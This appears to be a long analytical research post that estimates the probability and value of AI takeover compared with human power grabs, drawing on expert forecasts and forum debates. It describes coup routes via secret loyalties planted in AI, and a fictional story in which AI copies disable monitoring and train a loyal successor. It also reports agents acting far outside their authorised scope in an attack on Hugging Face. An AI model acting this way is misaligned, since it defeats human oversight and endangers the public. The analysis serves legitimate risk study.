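Many people who work on AI risk state a probability after thinking about how events might unfold. In his 2023 forum debate with Barnett, Greenblatt put the chance of AI takeover at perhaps 25%, without giving a deadline. By takeover he meant an autonomous AI coup or revolution, such as by breaking the law or bypassing the normal ways of transferring power. Barnett thought existing definitions of takeover were too ambiguous, because under some it was nearly inevitable and not inherently bad, while under others it was bad but not particularly likely.

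In September 2026, after a colleague resigned in protest, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10% (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). He also called the risk from present models low (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*), so his estimate depends on what he expects of future models. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, agreed that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", and added in the same interview that "Nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

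These two figures are for extinction, and they imply a much higher chance of takeover if most takeovers leave survivors. If AI causes extinction only by taking over, and one takeover in four leads to extinction, a 10% chance of extinction implies a 40% chance of takeover. Greenblatt thinks takeover is unlikely to lead to extinction, so his 25% for takeover may imply a lower risk of extinction than Hubinger's 10%.

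Other experts avoid numbers. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors put it between 60% and 80%. Others considered the risk low and the evidence very weak, and some thought that too little is known to make an estimate.

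Critics dispute both the probability estimates and the scenarios behind them. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that AI could easily produce a virus that kills everyone. He thinks most attempts would fail because the sequence, temperature and order of every step have to be right.

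Xing's objection is a good reason to lower estimates of extinction by this route. It matters less for takeover, which doesn't require killing everyone. Khlaaf's objection is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but it doesn't favour a low estimate over a high one. AI Impacts makes a related point in defence of its surveys, which is that any policy on AI already relies on some guess about the future, even if nobody states it.

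Scenarios can make an outcome seem more or less likely than it is. Each added detail makes a story easier to believe but less likely to come true exactly as told. Someone who can't think of a convincing route to an outcome may underestimate its likelihood, even if it could happen in many ways. Scenarios are most useful for finding out what an outcome would require.

About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which shows that agents can act together far outside their authorised scope. The attack doesn't show that they would try to gain lasting power over people, or that they could keep it if a government fought back.

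The main numerical estimates differ as much in what they cover as in their size:

| Who made the estimate | Date | Estimate | What counts | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 2021 | about 5% | existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | by 2070 |
| Greenblatt | 2023 | perhaps 25% | autonomous coup or revolution by AI | none given |
| AI researchers, from AI Impacts | 2023 | median 5% | extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | none given |
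| AI researchers, from Portfolio | December 2024 | median 10%, mean 18.3% | extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | none given |
| Expert panel, from Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | median 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid progress) | AI-caused deaths of over 10% of people within five years | by 2100 |
| Hubinger, from Los Angeles Times | September 2026 | over 10% | human extinction from AI | ten years |
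| Hinton, from International Business Times | September 2026 | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | ten years |

Greenblatt's definition is the closest to AI takeover, followed by Carlsmith's first five premises. Together they suggest a p_A of roughly 5% to 25%, but that range comes from only two people, and many informed people would choose a figure outside it. For example, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Scripps News that he thinks the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth dies.

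### Routes to a human power grab

Surveys provide less help with p_H. In AI Impacts' latest round, roughly 70% of researchers rated authoritarian rulers' use of AI to control their populations as a substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46% said the same of powerful AI with the wrong goals. These answers don't give a probability, since a person may worry more about one danger because it would start sooner, even if it seems no likelier.

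*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts placed centralisation of power among the five risks likely to cause the most severe harm within five years. They also gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome in that time, if the world carried on as usual. The study's examples of a catastrophe are more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, either of which could happen without anyone gaining near-total control.

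The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely it is that two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040, an outcome closer to a power grab. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives this roughly a 25% chance. This too falls well short of control over the world, and democracies can decline without AI. Most estimates of p_H therefore depend on judgements about how a grab could happen.

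*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes three ways AI could remove the main obstacle to a coup, which is that soldiers, officials and engineers can refuse to take part.

One route to a coup is to replace the people whose cooperation it needs. A head of state could do this by arming himself with loyal autonomous weapons. He could also fill the civil service with obedient AI, perhaps with the excuse that it is cheaper and faster. He doesn't have to hide whom the systems obey, since people may accept that a government's AI should follow the head of the government.

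Another way to seize power is to build a secret loyalty into an AI system. Someone at an AI company trains the system to serve him while it appears to serve its users, and governments and armed forces adopt it because it works well. If AI does most of the work of building its successors, it can pass the loyalty on to them, so a single act of tampering could eventually compromise systems across the state.

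The last is exclusive access to the strongest systems. If AI starts speeding up its own development, one project could move far ahead of its competitors. The few people who control it could have vast numbers of copies of its AI designing weapons, finding weaknesses in computer networks and planning political strategy, while everyone else has much weaker help. These people might also use their lead to plant secret loyalties in the systems they sell.

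*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) turns the second route into a story. In July 2027, the head of a fictional company called OpenBrain fears that the government will push him aside. He lacks the skill to tamper with his company's models and doesn't dare ask his engineers to do it. But he has access to an AI model that refuses nothing and keeps no logs, and copies of it already do most of the company's research. He persuades a few compliant employees to give him extra permissions on the pretext of a secret investigation into spies. The copies then disable the monitoring and train the next model to serve him. When the president creates a committee to oversee the company, that model talks the committee's other members out of seizing more power for themselves, and later makes its successor loyal to him too.

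Kastner works at the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed forecasts of AI development. He reports that the team's guesses for the chance of a company head using AI to become dictator, assuming the world avoids an AI takeover, run from 2% to 20%. The range reflects disagreement among colleagues, not a margin of error around a shared estimate. The guesses also exclude power grabs by groups of two or more people, and including those would raise the probability.

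For the plot in this story to succeed, developers must be able to give AI the goals they want, while nobody can reliably check what goals it has. Kastner admits that these two assumptions are in tension, though he thinks many people at the leading AI companies hold both. One company must also have a commanding lead, and its head must want to rule the world. The guesses of 2% to 20% cover a company head becoming dictator through any use of AI, so doubts about this particular plot are only a partial reason to lower them. The 23% estimate in *Paths to extreme power concentration* is higher, but it allows for up to 24 rulers.

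### How the two takeovers depend on each other

Someone who seizes power with AI needs AI that obeys. If the systems take control for themselves first, there is no power left for him to seize. This is why estimates of human power grabs usually assume that no AI takeover has happened. Using one in the expected-value formula requires a conversion:

p_H = (1 − p_A) × P(human power grab, given no AI takeover)

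If p_A is 20%, the world avoids AI takeover in 80% of cases. If a human power grab happens in 10% of those cases, p_H is 8% and p_C is 72%. With the same p_A, the AI Futures Project's range of 2% to 20% becomes 1.6% to 16%. Failing to multiply by 1 − p_A overstates p_H, and the error grows with p_A.

The 23% estimate assumes both superintelligence and AI that does what its controllers intend. But AI takeover could also fail to happen because AI never becomes strong enough, or because people contain systems that would have seized power if they could. If superintelligent, obedient AI exists in only 60% of all futures, and nobody could carry out a power grab without it, p_H is about 14%. Multiplying 23% by the full 80% chance of no AI takeover would give 18%.

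The gain from preventing a coup depends on what would have happened without it, which the formula doesn't show. In a forum discussion of AI-enabled coups, one participant argued that a successful coup mainly replaces futures in which nobody would have taken over. Someone staging a coup has to trust his AI systems, since most people oppose him and he can't easily use people to monitor the AIs. Misaligned systems would then have an excellent opportunity to keep power for themselves. If they hand it to him instead, alignment was probably going well, and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway.

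The other participant thought this evidence was weak. A misaligned AI that took over a country through a human because that was convenient might keep using that person for years. Because almost nobody wants a coup, a successful one would also be a sign of widespread neglect. A world that failed to take even the measures that help against both kinds of takeover, such as better information security, has probably neglected basic alignment work too. On this view, many of the worlds in which a coup succeeds would have been in serious danger of AI takeover even if the coup had not happened.

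They also disagreed about what would follow a coup. The second participant argued that it might end the race between companies in one country, but rivals abroad would still be racing. The first replied that a country with a large lead and AI strong enough for a coup could soon end the international race as well, though he conceded that this wouldn't hold if the race were close. They also noticed that they disagreed partly about definitions, since the first participant's argument holds only if a coup that leaves the ruler as a figurehead for AI counts as an AI takeover.

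Whether preventing coups does any good can depend on what would happen instead. Suppose the probabilities are 20% for an AI takeover, 8% for a human power grab and 72% for neither, and use the earlier invented values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for those outcomes. If every prevented power grab leads to a future without a takeover, prevention gains 0.08 × (0.3 − 0.2), or 0.008. If half of them lead to an AI takeover instead, the average value of what follows is 0.2, and the gain is zero. The case that the alternative to a coup would have been mainly harmless seems somewhat stronger when the AI has clearly handed over power and kept obeying for a long time, but nobody could be sure of that soon after the coup.

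### Why collective failure has no comparable probability

The p_C of 72% in this example is not the probability that humanity makes poor decisions. Apart from borderline cases, a takeover either happens or doesn't, but nearly every future without one will fall short of the best feasible future by some amount. Somebody would have to decide how large a shortfall counts as failure before collective decision failure could be given a probability.

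The probability of collective decision failure depends on how low a future's value must be to count as failure. Suppose the values of futures without a takeover are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, so that their average, V_C, is 0.3. The probability of failure in these futures is then 17% if failure means a value below 0.1, and 83% if it means a value below 0.5.

The uncertainty about collective decisions belongs in V_C instead. Particular events, such as the collapse of a treaty on the use of space or a pandemic that no government prepared for, can still have their own probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance that a catastrophe from any cause, including AI, would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. If nobody seizes power, the lasting harm from such an event counts in V_C.

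## Estimating the value of a future controlled by AI

The stakes of an AI takeover depend as much on V_A, the value of the future afterwards, as on the probability of a takeover. Estimates of V_A range from almost nothing to about the value humans would have achieved. Most of the disagreement is about what AI systems would do with the rest of the universe, because Earth is a tiny part of what they could reach. V_A depends on their goals, on whether they or the beings they create can feel anything, and on who else might have used the same stars.

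### The published figures and their units

In his 2023 debate with Barnett, Greenblatt guessed that AI systems that take over would achieve 10% to 30% of the value that the future would have had under human control. Barnett replied that if AI were built the next day, he would put the value of aligned AI at 100% and unaligned AI at 15%. If people waited a century, he thought aligned AI would be worth 50% and unaligned AI 25%. He added that he hadn't thought much about the exact numbers.

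In an earlier essay on when unaligned AI would be morally valuable, Christiano guessed that unaligned AI pursuing its own goals could recover 25% of the expected value that people lose by building it. He said that more thought might change his estimate to 0% or to above 90%.

| Who | Estimate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 10% to 30% | the value of a future under human control |
| Barnett | 15% if built now, 25% if built in a century | the value of a future with aligned AI built now |
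| Christiano | 25%, perhaps anywhere from 0% to over 90% | the expected value lost by building unaligned AI |

None of these figures uses the best feasible future as its unit, so converting them requires an estimate of how good the human-controlled future would be. If the human-controlled future is worth 0.10 and an AI takeover would achieve 20% of its value, V_A is 0.02 and the loss from a takeover is 0.08. If the human-controlled future is worth 0.50, the same 20% gives a V_A of 0.10 and a loss of 0.40. People who expect more of humanity therefore get both a higher V_A and a larger loss from the same percentage.

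Human control includes rule by dictators, so its average value in the earlier invented example is about 0.29, counting both human power grabs and futures without a takeover. Greenblatt's range would then put V_A between 0.03 and 0.09, below the 0.1 in that example.

Barnett and Greenblatt were valuing different things, although Barnett's 15% falls inside Greenblatt's range and Greenblatt wondered whether they had only minor quantitative disagreements. Greenblatt was thinking about the resources of the distant future. Barnett cares mostly about people alive now and their communities, which is why he thinks a century's delay would halve the value of even aligned AI. His figure also covers unaligned AI that never takes over, and Greenblatt said he would feel better about such systems.

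In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Barnett concluded that aligning AI with human preferences is plausibly about neutral for total utilitarians, who don't mind whose wellbeing they increase. On that view, a future under unaligned AI would be worth roughly as much as one under aligned AI. The same person can therefore defend an estimate of 15% or one near 100%, depending on which moral view he applies.

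### The case that almost nothing would remain

In *Losing the Future*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a region of space ten thousand years from now where machinery encloses every star to harvest its energy and nobody is happy about any of it. They argue that the distant future will contain a specific thing, such as joy, mainly if something powerful wants it there more than the alternatives. Humans would presumably choose a future with happiness and people who care about one another, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no reason why AI training would reliably produce a system that wants the same.

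Happiness might still appear as a side effect if minds needed it to work well, but Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt this. The chess computer Deep Blue played well without feeling anything, and replacing its estimate of its winning chances with pleasure and pain wouldn't have made it more efficient. They recall that AI enthusiasts in the 2000s insisted that the only realistic way to build AI was to copy a human brain neuron by neuron, but engineers found another way. They suspect that consciousness will likewise turn out to be one way of thinking among many, and that an AI that started out conscious might remove its consciousness if being conscious served none of its goals.

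Yudkowsky and Soares are less certain about this than their book's title suggests. They put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at significantly less than 50%, and the chance that it would care about happy experiences lower still. Suppose the chance that it would care about happy experiences is 10%. An AI that valued only pleasure might fill the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel it. Someone who thinks pleasure is all that matters might rate this as a best feasible future. For them, V_A would be about 0.1 even if the other 90% of cases were worth nothing, so an AI-controlled future would be worth as much as a human-controlled future valued at 0.10. Yudkowsky and Soares would consider a future filled with these brains a tragedy, because it would contain no friendship, variety or full lives.

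### Value by accident and value on purpose

Barnett thinks an AI civilisation could contain a lot of value that nobody aimed for. He imagines conscious paperclip makers who enjoy making paperclips. He argues that a person's desire for a luxury watch is just as arbitrary, but satisfying it can still make the person happy. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of his brief posts, he says unaligned AIs have moral value comparable to that of humans, because various theories that treat consciousness as a physical process imply that AIs would be conscious.

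He also points to octopuses, which many people believe are conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a simple flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different nervous systems, it may develop in AI as well. This is a reasonable argument against treating consciousness as a rare accident, but it is weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares, because evolution worked with nerve cells, while an AI redesigning itself could choose from many more ways of thinking.

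Barnett's other argument lowers the estimated value of a future controlled by humans. Few people are total utilitarians. Apart from having children, most people show no strong wish to add happy beings to the universe, and they breed animals mainly to use them. Many would rather preserve a wilderness than cover it with data centres full of happy digital minds. Barnett expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. Whether the AIs serving them are conscious would then depend on whether conscious or unconscious AIs work more efficiently, as it would for AIs working for other AIs.

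In the comments, Greenblatt replied that nearly all value will come from somebody trying to create it. A computer designed to produce the best possible experiences could create far more value than one designed to run a factory. The people who want the first kind wouldn't need to be a majority. Suppose altruists own 10% of all resources and people competing for status own the other 90%. The status seekers might spend their money on land on Earth or the best-looking stars, and sell their computing power cheaply. Most computing power would then go to the altruists.

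AI altruists could make the same trades, so this argument holds only if there is some reason to expect better aims from humans. Greenblatt expects thoughtful people who reflect for a long time to reach moral views fairly close to his own, and he expects AIs to agree with him less. Even an AI that wanted to create good experiences might have a different idea of what makes them good. By Greenblatt's standards, it could easily produce a hundred times less value per unit of computing power.

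Barnett objected that a selfish being who makes itself happy adds as much happiness as an altruist who makes someone else happy. Greenblatt answered that ten billion people enjoying themselves would leave most of the universe's potential unused, while an altruist could keep creating new beings. But Barnett could also use this point about population size, because a small and very rich human population might be worth less than a far larger population of individually poorer AIs.

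Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a simpler reason to prefer human control. Suppose a million different sets of values are compatible with human moral ideas, and humanity holds 1,000 of them in equal shares, including Shah's. An aligned AI would give his values a weight of one in 1,000. An unaligned AI that draws its values at random from the million would give them an expected weight of one in a million. Anyone who favors some of the values humanity now holds should therefore expect to lose from such a draw, even if the AI isn't hostile.

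Barnett replied that each new human generation also draws its values afresh, and that hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 years ago. Shah admitted this worried him a little, but he shares much more background with future humans than with an unaligned AI, so he expects their values to be closer to his. The size of the loss depends almost entirely on how much closer they are. If an AI trained on human writing has an even chance of inheriting the human mixture of values and otherwise draws its values at random, the expected weight on Shah's values falls by about half rather than by a factor of 1,000.

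### Children, corporations and aliens

Christiano asks which unaligned AIs people should be willing to hand the universe to. He calls an AI a *good successor* if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction has zero value, a good successor must achieve more than 90% of the value that aligned AI would. The AIs in Greenblatt's estimate fall far short of this.

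Christiano observed that many people feel they should be happy for humanity's AI descendants whatever those descendants choose to do, much as parents are for their children. He thought it would be just as accurate to compare AI to corporations. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe pursuing profit, or some garbled version of it, and create nothing of value. A company might even make such an AI better than humans at seeming human, so that anyone who objected to handing it power would look like a monster. He thought people should treat a conscious AI well, but that this obligation gave them no reason to approve of its plans for the universe.

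Barnett replies that even an AI that wanted to maximise PepsiCo's profit could be conscious and enjoy doing it. He also thinks an AI trained on human writing is unlikely to be so single-minded. Christiano conceded that neither comparison is accurate. The comparisons help show that an outcome is conceivable, but they give little reason to choose 15% over 90%.

Christiano also disagreed with people who think no unaligned AI could be a good successor. He imagined people simulating evolution until it produced a civilisation, then giving it control of the real world. If it came from the same range of possible civilisations as humanity, he saw little reason to expect it to be worse than humanity. People could test it first, and hand over power only if its members would do the same for somebody else. That would stop selfish civilisations from exploiting generous ones. He admitted that this was a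 hopelessly impractical way to build AI, and one commenter doubted that anyone could predict an alien society well enough to run the test. Even with a good successor available, Christiano would strongly prefer aligned AI, because it lets people keep thinking before they do anything irreversible.

Greenblatt largely agrees with the essay. In the 2023 debate, he guessed that aliens would achieve 50% to 90% of the value of human control, compared with 10% to 30% for AI that had taken over. He thinks people should be fairly willing to swap places with aliens, because aliens would have evolved in a position somewhat like ours. His main worry was that typical aliens might be sadistic or lack empathy. He would also be fairly happy to hand control to dogs that somebody had carefully made as intelligent as humans.

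An AI would have a very different history. Greenblatt described one that spends the equivalent of 100 million years learning to predict low-quality text. Its developers then select it for results, which in practice rewards it for tricking them and ruthlessly pursuing reward. He considered this history somewhat worse than the typical case. By his estimate, models at the time learned from the equivalent of up to three million years of text, at one word or word fragment per second.

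Barnett called Greenblatt's ranking bizarre. He expected AI to end up closer to us than literal aliens would be, because it learns from human writing and its developers will try hard to make it share their aims. He added that evolution rewards deception too, and that people might not do what they say they would do as world dictator. Greenblatt didn't strongly dispute that aliens and humans also have reasons to deceive. He was concerned about the ruthless pursuit of reward, and he took a successful takeover as strong evidence that developers had failed to give the AI the values they wanted.

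Some later writing supports Barnett's side of this argument. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay by a researcher who was about to join Anthropic, questions whether AI will be as alien as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, because training on a vast amount of human content plausibly gives models many human-like traits. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes about deaths from AI takeover thought that language models do seem to have a mixture of motivations, including kindness towards people. But the commenter also saw about a 50% chance that more capable systems, after reasoning about their goals, would end up pursuing only their strongest motivation.

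Kindness in today's models is only weak evidence about V_A. Developers train models to be considerate, so a model with other aims might also act considerately until it had power. Bad behaviour is hard to interpret too. For example, we can infer little from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face about what AI agents would do if they controlled a galaxy. The systems that take over may also differ from the rest. If 95 out of 100 systems are kind and never seize power, but the other five do, V_A depends only on those five. Davidson notes that a system that takes over might have values so alien that it would do nothing of value.

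### Human deaths and lost long-term value

An AI could kill everyone and still create a good future, or spare everyone and waste the resources of space. In notes published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt focuses on the deaths. He guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of all living people in expectation, with about a 25% chance of human extinction.

People might die because killing them made the takeover easier, or because the AI wanted to harm or change them. They might also die as a by-product of industry, if the AI boiled the oceans or took the planet apart for materials. Greenblatt thinks industry would kill everybody if the AI had no motive to prevent it. But a very small motive could be enough, because moving people into shelters would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, which would lose it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

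An AI might have such a motive because it cared slightly about people, or because it expected aliens or other AIs to reward it for keeping them alive. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that some small motive exists and a 20% chance that a small motive would not suffice, for example because several AIs were racing to expand. Multiplying 85% by the remaining 80% gives about a 70% chance that people survive for this reason. After allowing for an AI that cares much more than this, he puts extinction from industrial expansion at 15%. The rest of the 25% comes from killing during the takeover and from AIs that want people dead.

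One commenter thought this reasoning overlooked how much a small share could be worth, since a billionth of the reachable universe could still be an entire galaxy with a hundred billion stars. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Similarly, an AI could sincerely prefer a living Earth to a dead one and still prefer another galaxy to either.

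Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, which makes an agent spend a small fraction of whatever it has on leaving others alone. He argued that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everybody on Earth to gain one more galaxy. In the later discussion, he gave about a 35% chance that AIs would intrinsically care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. He was more hopeful that trade would give them a reason to do so. But he had become a little less optimistic since writing the notes, and he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people, from about 25% to about 35%.

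Soares expects a worse outcome, and in *But why would the AI kill us?* he asks why an AI would leave clever antagonists alive, especially when they could build a rival. Christiano replies that killing people would gain an AI only about a billionth to a trillionth of its resources, and he puts the chance of billions of deaths closer to 50% than 99%.

Whether an AI spares humanity may matter a little or a lot to V_A, depending on how value grows with resources. Suppose that one AI kills everyone and then fills a billion galaxies with happy beings, while another keeps all eight billion people safe and comfortable on Earth and turns everything else into paperclips. On a *linear view*, twice the resources, used well, produce twice the value, so the first future is enormously better. Eight billion deaths are horrific, but the loss is tiny compared with the value of a billion flourishing galaxies.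 On a *bounded view*, value has a ceiling, and a flourishing Earth might already be close to it. Someone with that view could rate the second future nearly as highly as one under human control, so for them the chance that an AI spares humanity could be the most important part of V_A.

### When AI control would be worse than extinction

V_A could also be negative. A commenter on Christiano's essay, who had co-written a paper about vast future suffering, argued that pain may have evolved because it's the simplest way to guide behaviour. If so, an AI that didn't care about suffering might build enormous numbers of workers that feel pain. Yudkowsky and Soares think efficient minds won't need pain or pleasure, which would make an empty universe more likely and this danger smaller.

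Even an AI that caused no suffering could do harm by displacing aliens who would have used the space well, as in the earlier paperclip example. Forethought gives a formula for the size of this effect. Let f be the expected value of the future before allowing for aliens, and f* the value of a best feasible future. If life from Earth never spread, aliens would use a fraction A of the resources that it would otherwise have used. The formula assumes that the two civilisations split contested resources evenly and use them equally well, and that value is proportional to resources. Life from Earth then displaces alien activity worth fA/2, so the corrected value is

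F = (f − fA/2) / (f* − fA/2)

For example, if f is 0.10, f* is 1 and A is 0.5, the displaced activity is worth 0.025, and the value of the future falls from 0.10 to about 0.077. An AI with worthless goals would displace the same aliens and create nothing of value, so a future it controlled would be worth −0.025 / 0.975, or about −0.026. Human extinction without an AI successor would be worth zero. On these assumptions, humanity would do less harm by destroying itself in a nuclear war than by building such an AI.

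An AI that achieved 20% of the value of the human future, or 0.02 before the correction, would also come out slightly below zero, because the aliens would have created more value with their share of the resources. But this result reverses if aliens use resources only 70% as well as humans, the middle of Greenblatt's range. The displaced activity would then be worth 0.0175, leaving the AI slightly above zero.

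The correction affects the comparison between AI and human control much less, because humans would displace the aliens too. In this example, the correction widens the gap between the human future and one controlled by a worthless AI from 0.10 to about 0.103.

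## Estimating the value of a future controlled by a few people

V_H, the value of the future after a human power grab, depends on what sort of person would seize that much power and what they would do once nobody could threaten them. History is only a partial guide to either, because no dictator has ever ruled the whole world, lived for centuries or managed without other people's work, and a ruler with advanced AI might do all three.

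### Davidson's case against human rulers

Davidson expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better, on average, than a randomly chosen person, because AI systems and humans get their values in different ways. Selfishness and cruelty often benefited our ancestors, so evolution left people with a strong instinct to be selfish when they can get away with it. People also still learn from everyday life that subtle selfishness benefits them. AI companies try to reward only good behaviour, and they can monitor a system's actions, and even its thinking, much more easily than society can monitor a person's. They also train their systems extensively to be ethical, open-minded and kind.

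He is less sure about superhuman systems, which might earn rewards by tricking developers into overrating the systems' work. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Davidson's note thought the problem was more fundamental, because any clever enough system would behave well in training to get the reward. Another commenter guessed that Anthropic's model Claude was probably more altruistic and cooperative than the median Western person in simulated games. But Claude had no money to gain or lose in those games, so it gave up nothing by being generous.

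People also hurt one another out of sadism or revenge. Davidson thinks an AI with alien values wouldn't, and he expects developers to avoid rewarding such traits. An AI that turned the galaxies into paperclips would create a future worth about nothing, but a vengeful ruler who kept his enemies alive to punish them could create one worth much less than nothing. One reader commented that, depending on your values, extinction caused by AI could be better than rule by some humans. The argument that human rule could be worse is weaker if AI systems would cause suffering as a by-product, for example by building workers that feel pain.

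Davidson also considers competence "a very big deal". A human ruler might handle a threat badly, make a disastrous commitment, or let somebody develop an invention that could destroy civilisation. An AI able to take over the world would have to be extremely smart, and Davidson expects it to avoid such errors. He accepts that a human who followed AI advice could do equally well, so the concern applies only to rulers who ignore good advice.

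People vary enormously in how moral they are, and those willing to take over are more likely to have *dark-triad* traits: narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance), psychopathy (a lack of empathy and remorse) and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). Some people may not even mind human extinction. In a footnote, Davidson mentions a 2024 survey of such views by Critch, who calls them "successionism".

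### Davidson's doubts about automated training

Davidson based his optimism on the chatbots of early 2025, whose developers had trained them mainly to be helpful, harmless and honest. He expects later systems to learn mostly from tasks that a computer grades automatically, such as games, software projects and AI research. Such training rewards whatever makes a system productive. A system trained this way might come to care about making progress every minute, using resources well and never doing more than the task requires. It might even come to dislike seeing a clock that shows the task is running late.

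An AI with such drives could use the future for something almost worthless to humans. Davidson still thinks some training in kindness would have an effect, and he expects these systems to waste large parts of the future but create a lot of value with the rest. The mixture would probably vary by industry, since an AI that works in counselling or education might get a lot of training in kindness, while one in logistics or engineering might get very little. He suggests training AI software engineers in a virtual company, where they deal with colleagues and customers, and sometimes grading them on how they treat people as well as on whether their code works.

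Evan Hubinger (evhub on LessWrong) thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy but wrong if it is hard. He guessed that Davidson would be right if developers kept training models to predict text and then added a little training in good behaviour. He didn't expect them to, because systems such as OpenAI's o1 already learned much more from whether they got the right result. Davidson asked whether harder alignment made takeover worse or only more likely. Hubinger answered that it did both, because the systems that took over would also have worse values.

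Davidson doubts that AI will care about anything truly alien, because he thinks humans and AI use much the same concepts. A critic replied that AI systems often learn goals quite different from the ones their trainers intended. A third reader pointed out that this is mainly evidence about whether AI will care about what people tell it to, while Davidson's claim was that AI will care about things that are easy to express in human concepts. The critic called this objection reasonable and agreed that researchers can usually describe the mistaken goals of simple systems in human terms, such as identifying rulers instead of tumours. He expected this to become harder with more complex systems, but admitted that he had no strong evidence.

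### How selection can reverse the comparison

V_A and V_H depend on which AI systems and people seize power, and these may be very different from the average. Davidson illustrates this with a graph of two distributions and a line marking how bad an agent's values must be for it to seize power. An example with invented numbers shows how this works.

Suppose we score everyone's values by human moral standards, so that a higher score is better and the average person gets 0. Human scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of people score between −1 and 1. AI systems average 1, but their standard deviation is 2 because their values are much less certain. Only people and AI systems that score below −1 seize power.

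In a normal distribution with mean m and spread s, the average score of everyone below a cut-off c is

m − s × φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = (c − m)/s

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve that lies below z. In this example z is −1 for both humans and AI systems, so 16% of each seize power and φ(z)/Φ(z) is about 1.525. The AI systems that seize power average 1 − 2 × 1.525, or about −2.05, while the humans who do so average about −1.53. The AI systems that seize power are therefore worse than the humans who do, even though AI systems are better than humans on average.

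The reversal depends on the wide spread of AI values. If their spread were 1, the same as for humans, only about 2% of AI systems would score below −1. Those systems would average about −1.37, so the humans who seize power would be worse.

Davidson then corrects his graph. Whether someone seizes power, he argues, depends less on their long-term goals than on their *restraint*, meaning their willingness to cooperate and to respect the law and other people's property and freedom. Even an agent with excellent goals could achieve more by taking over, so good goals alone don't prevent a takeover. An AI takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to teach restraint, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to teach good values. Davidson thinks restraint may be harder to teach for reasons that don't apply to good values.

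Suppose, then, that the least restrained 16% of humans and of AI systems seize power. On average, their restraint is 1.525 standard deviations below the mean. If the correlation between restraint and good values is r, their average score for values is

m − r × s × 1.525

If the spreads are the original 2 for AI and 1 for humans, and the correlations are 0.3 for AI and 0.8 for humans, the AI systems that seize power average about 0.09 and the humans who do so average about −1.22. AI takeover then looks better by a wide margin. But if the correlation for AI is also 0.8, the AI average falls to −1.44 and AI takeover looks worse again.

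| Who seizes power | AI average | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| Values below −1, AI spread of 2 | −2.05 | −1.53 |
| Values below −1, AI spread of 1 | −1.37 | −1.53 |
| Least restrained 16%, correlations of 0.3 (AI) and 0.8 (human) | 0.09 | −1.22 |
| Least restrained 16%, correlation of 0.8 for both | −1.44 | −1.22 |

All the inputs are invented. If the chance of seizing power depends on restraint, the correlations determine which takeover is worse. With the human correlation fixed at 0.8, the ranking reverses when the AI correlation passes about 0.73. Nobody has measured either correlation in people or AI systems able to take over the world.

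Both correlations that favour AI are open to doubt. A system that learned to cheat its way to rewards might lack both restraint and good values for the same reason, which would make the AI correlation high. A decent person might seize power because his AI told him that the world would otherwise end in disaster. If that happened often, the human correlation might be closer to 0.3, and the human average would rise to −0.46.

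How a takeover becomes possible also affects who can carry it out. One commenter on Davidson's note considered an AI company that failed to protect its model's weights, the files needed to run a copy. Whoever stole them would be able and willing to break into a large company or the US government, and the commenter thought the typical result would be worse than a typical AI takeover. Good security would probably put a better group in control. V_H may therefore be much lower for power grabs that begin with theft than for those by an elected leader or a company head.

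A better average score doesn't guarantee a higher conditional value either. Suppose that only agents scoring above 2 would create a future worth anything. With correlations of 0.3 and 0.8, about one in six of the AI systems that seize power would score above 2, and practically none of the humans would. In the first example, no agent that seizes power scores above −1, so V_A and V_H would both be zero even though the average scores differ.

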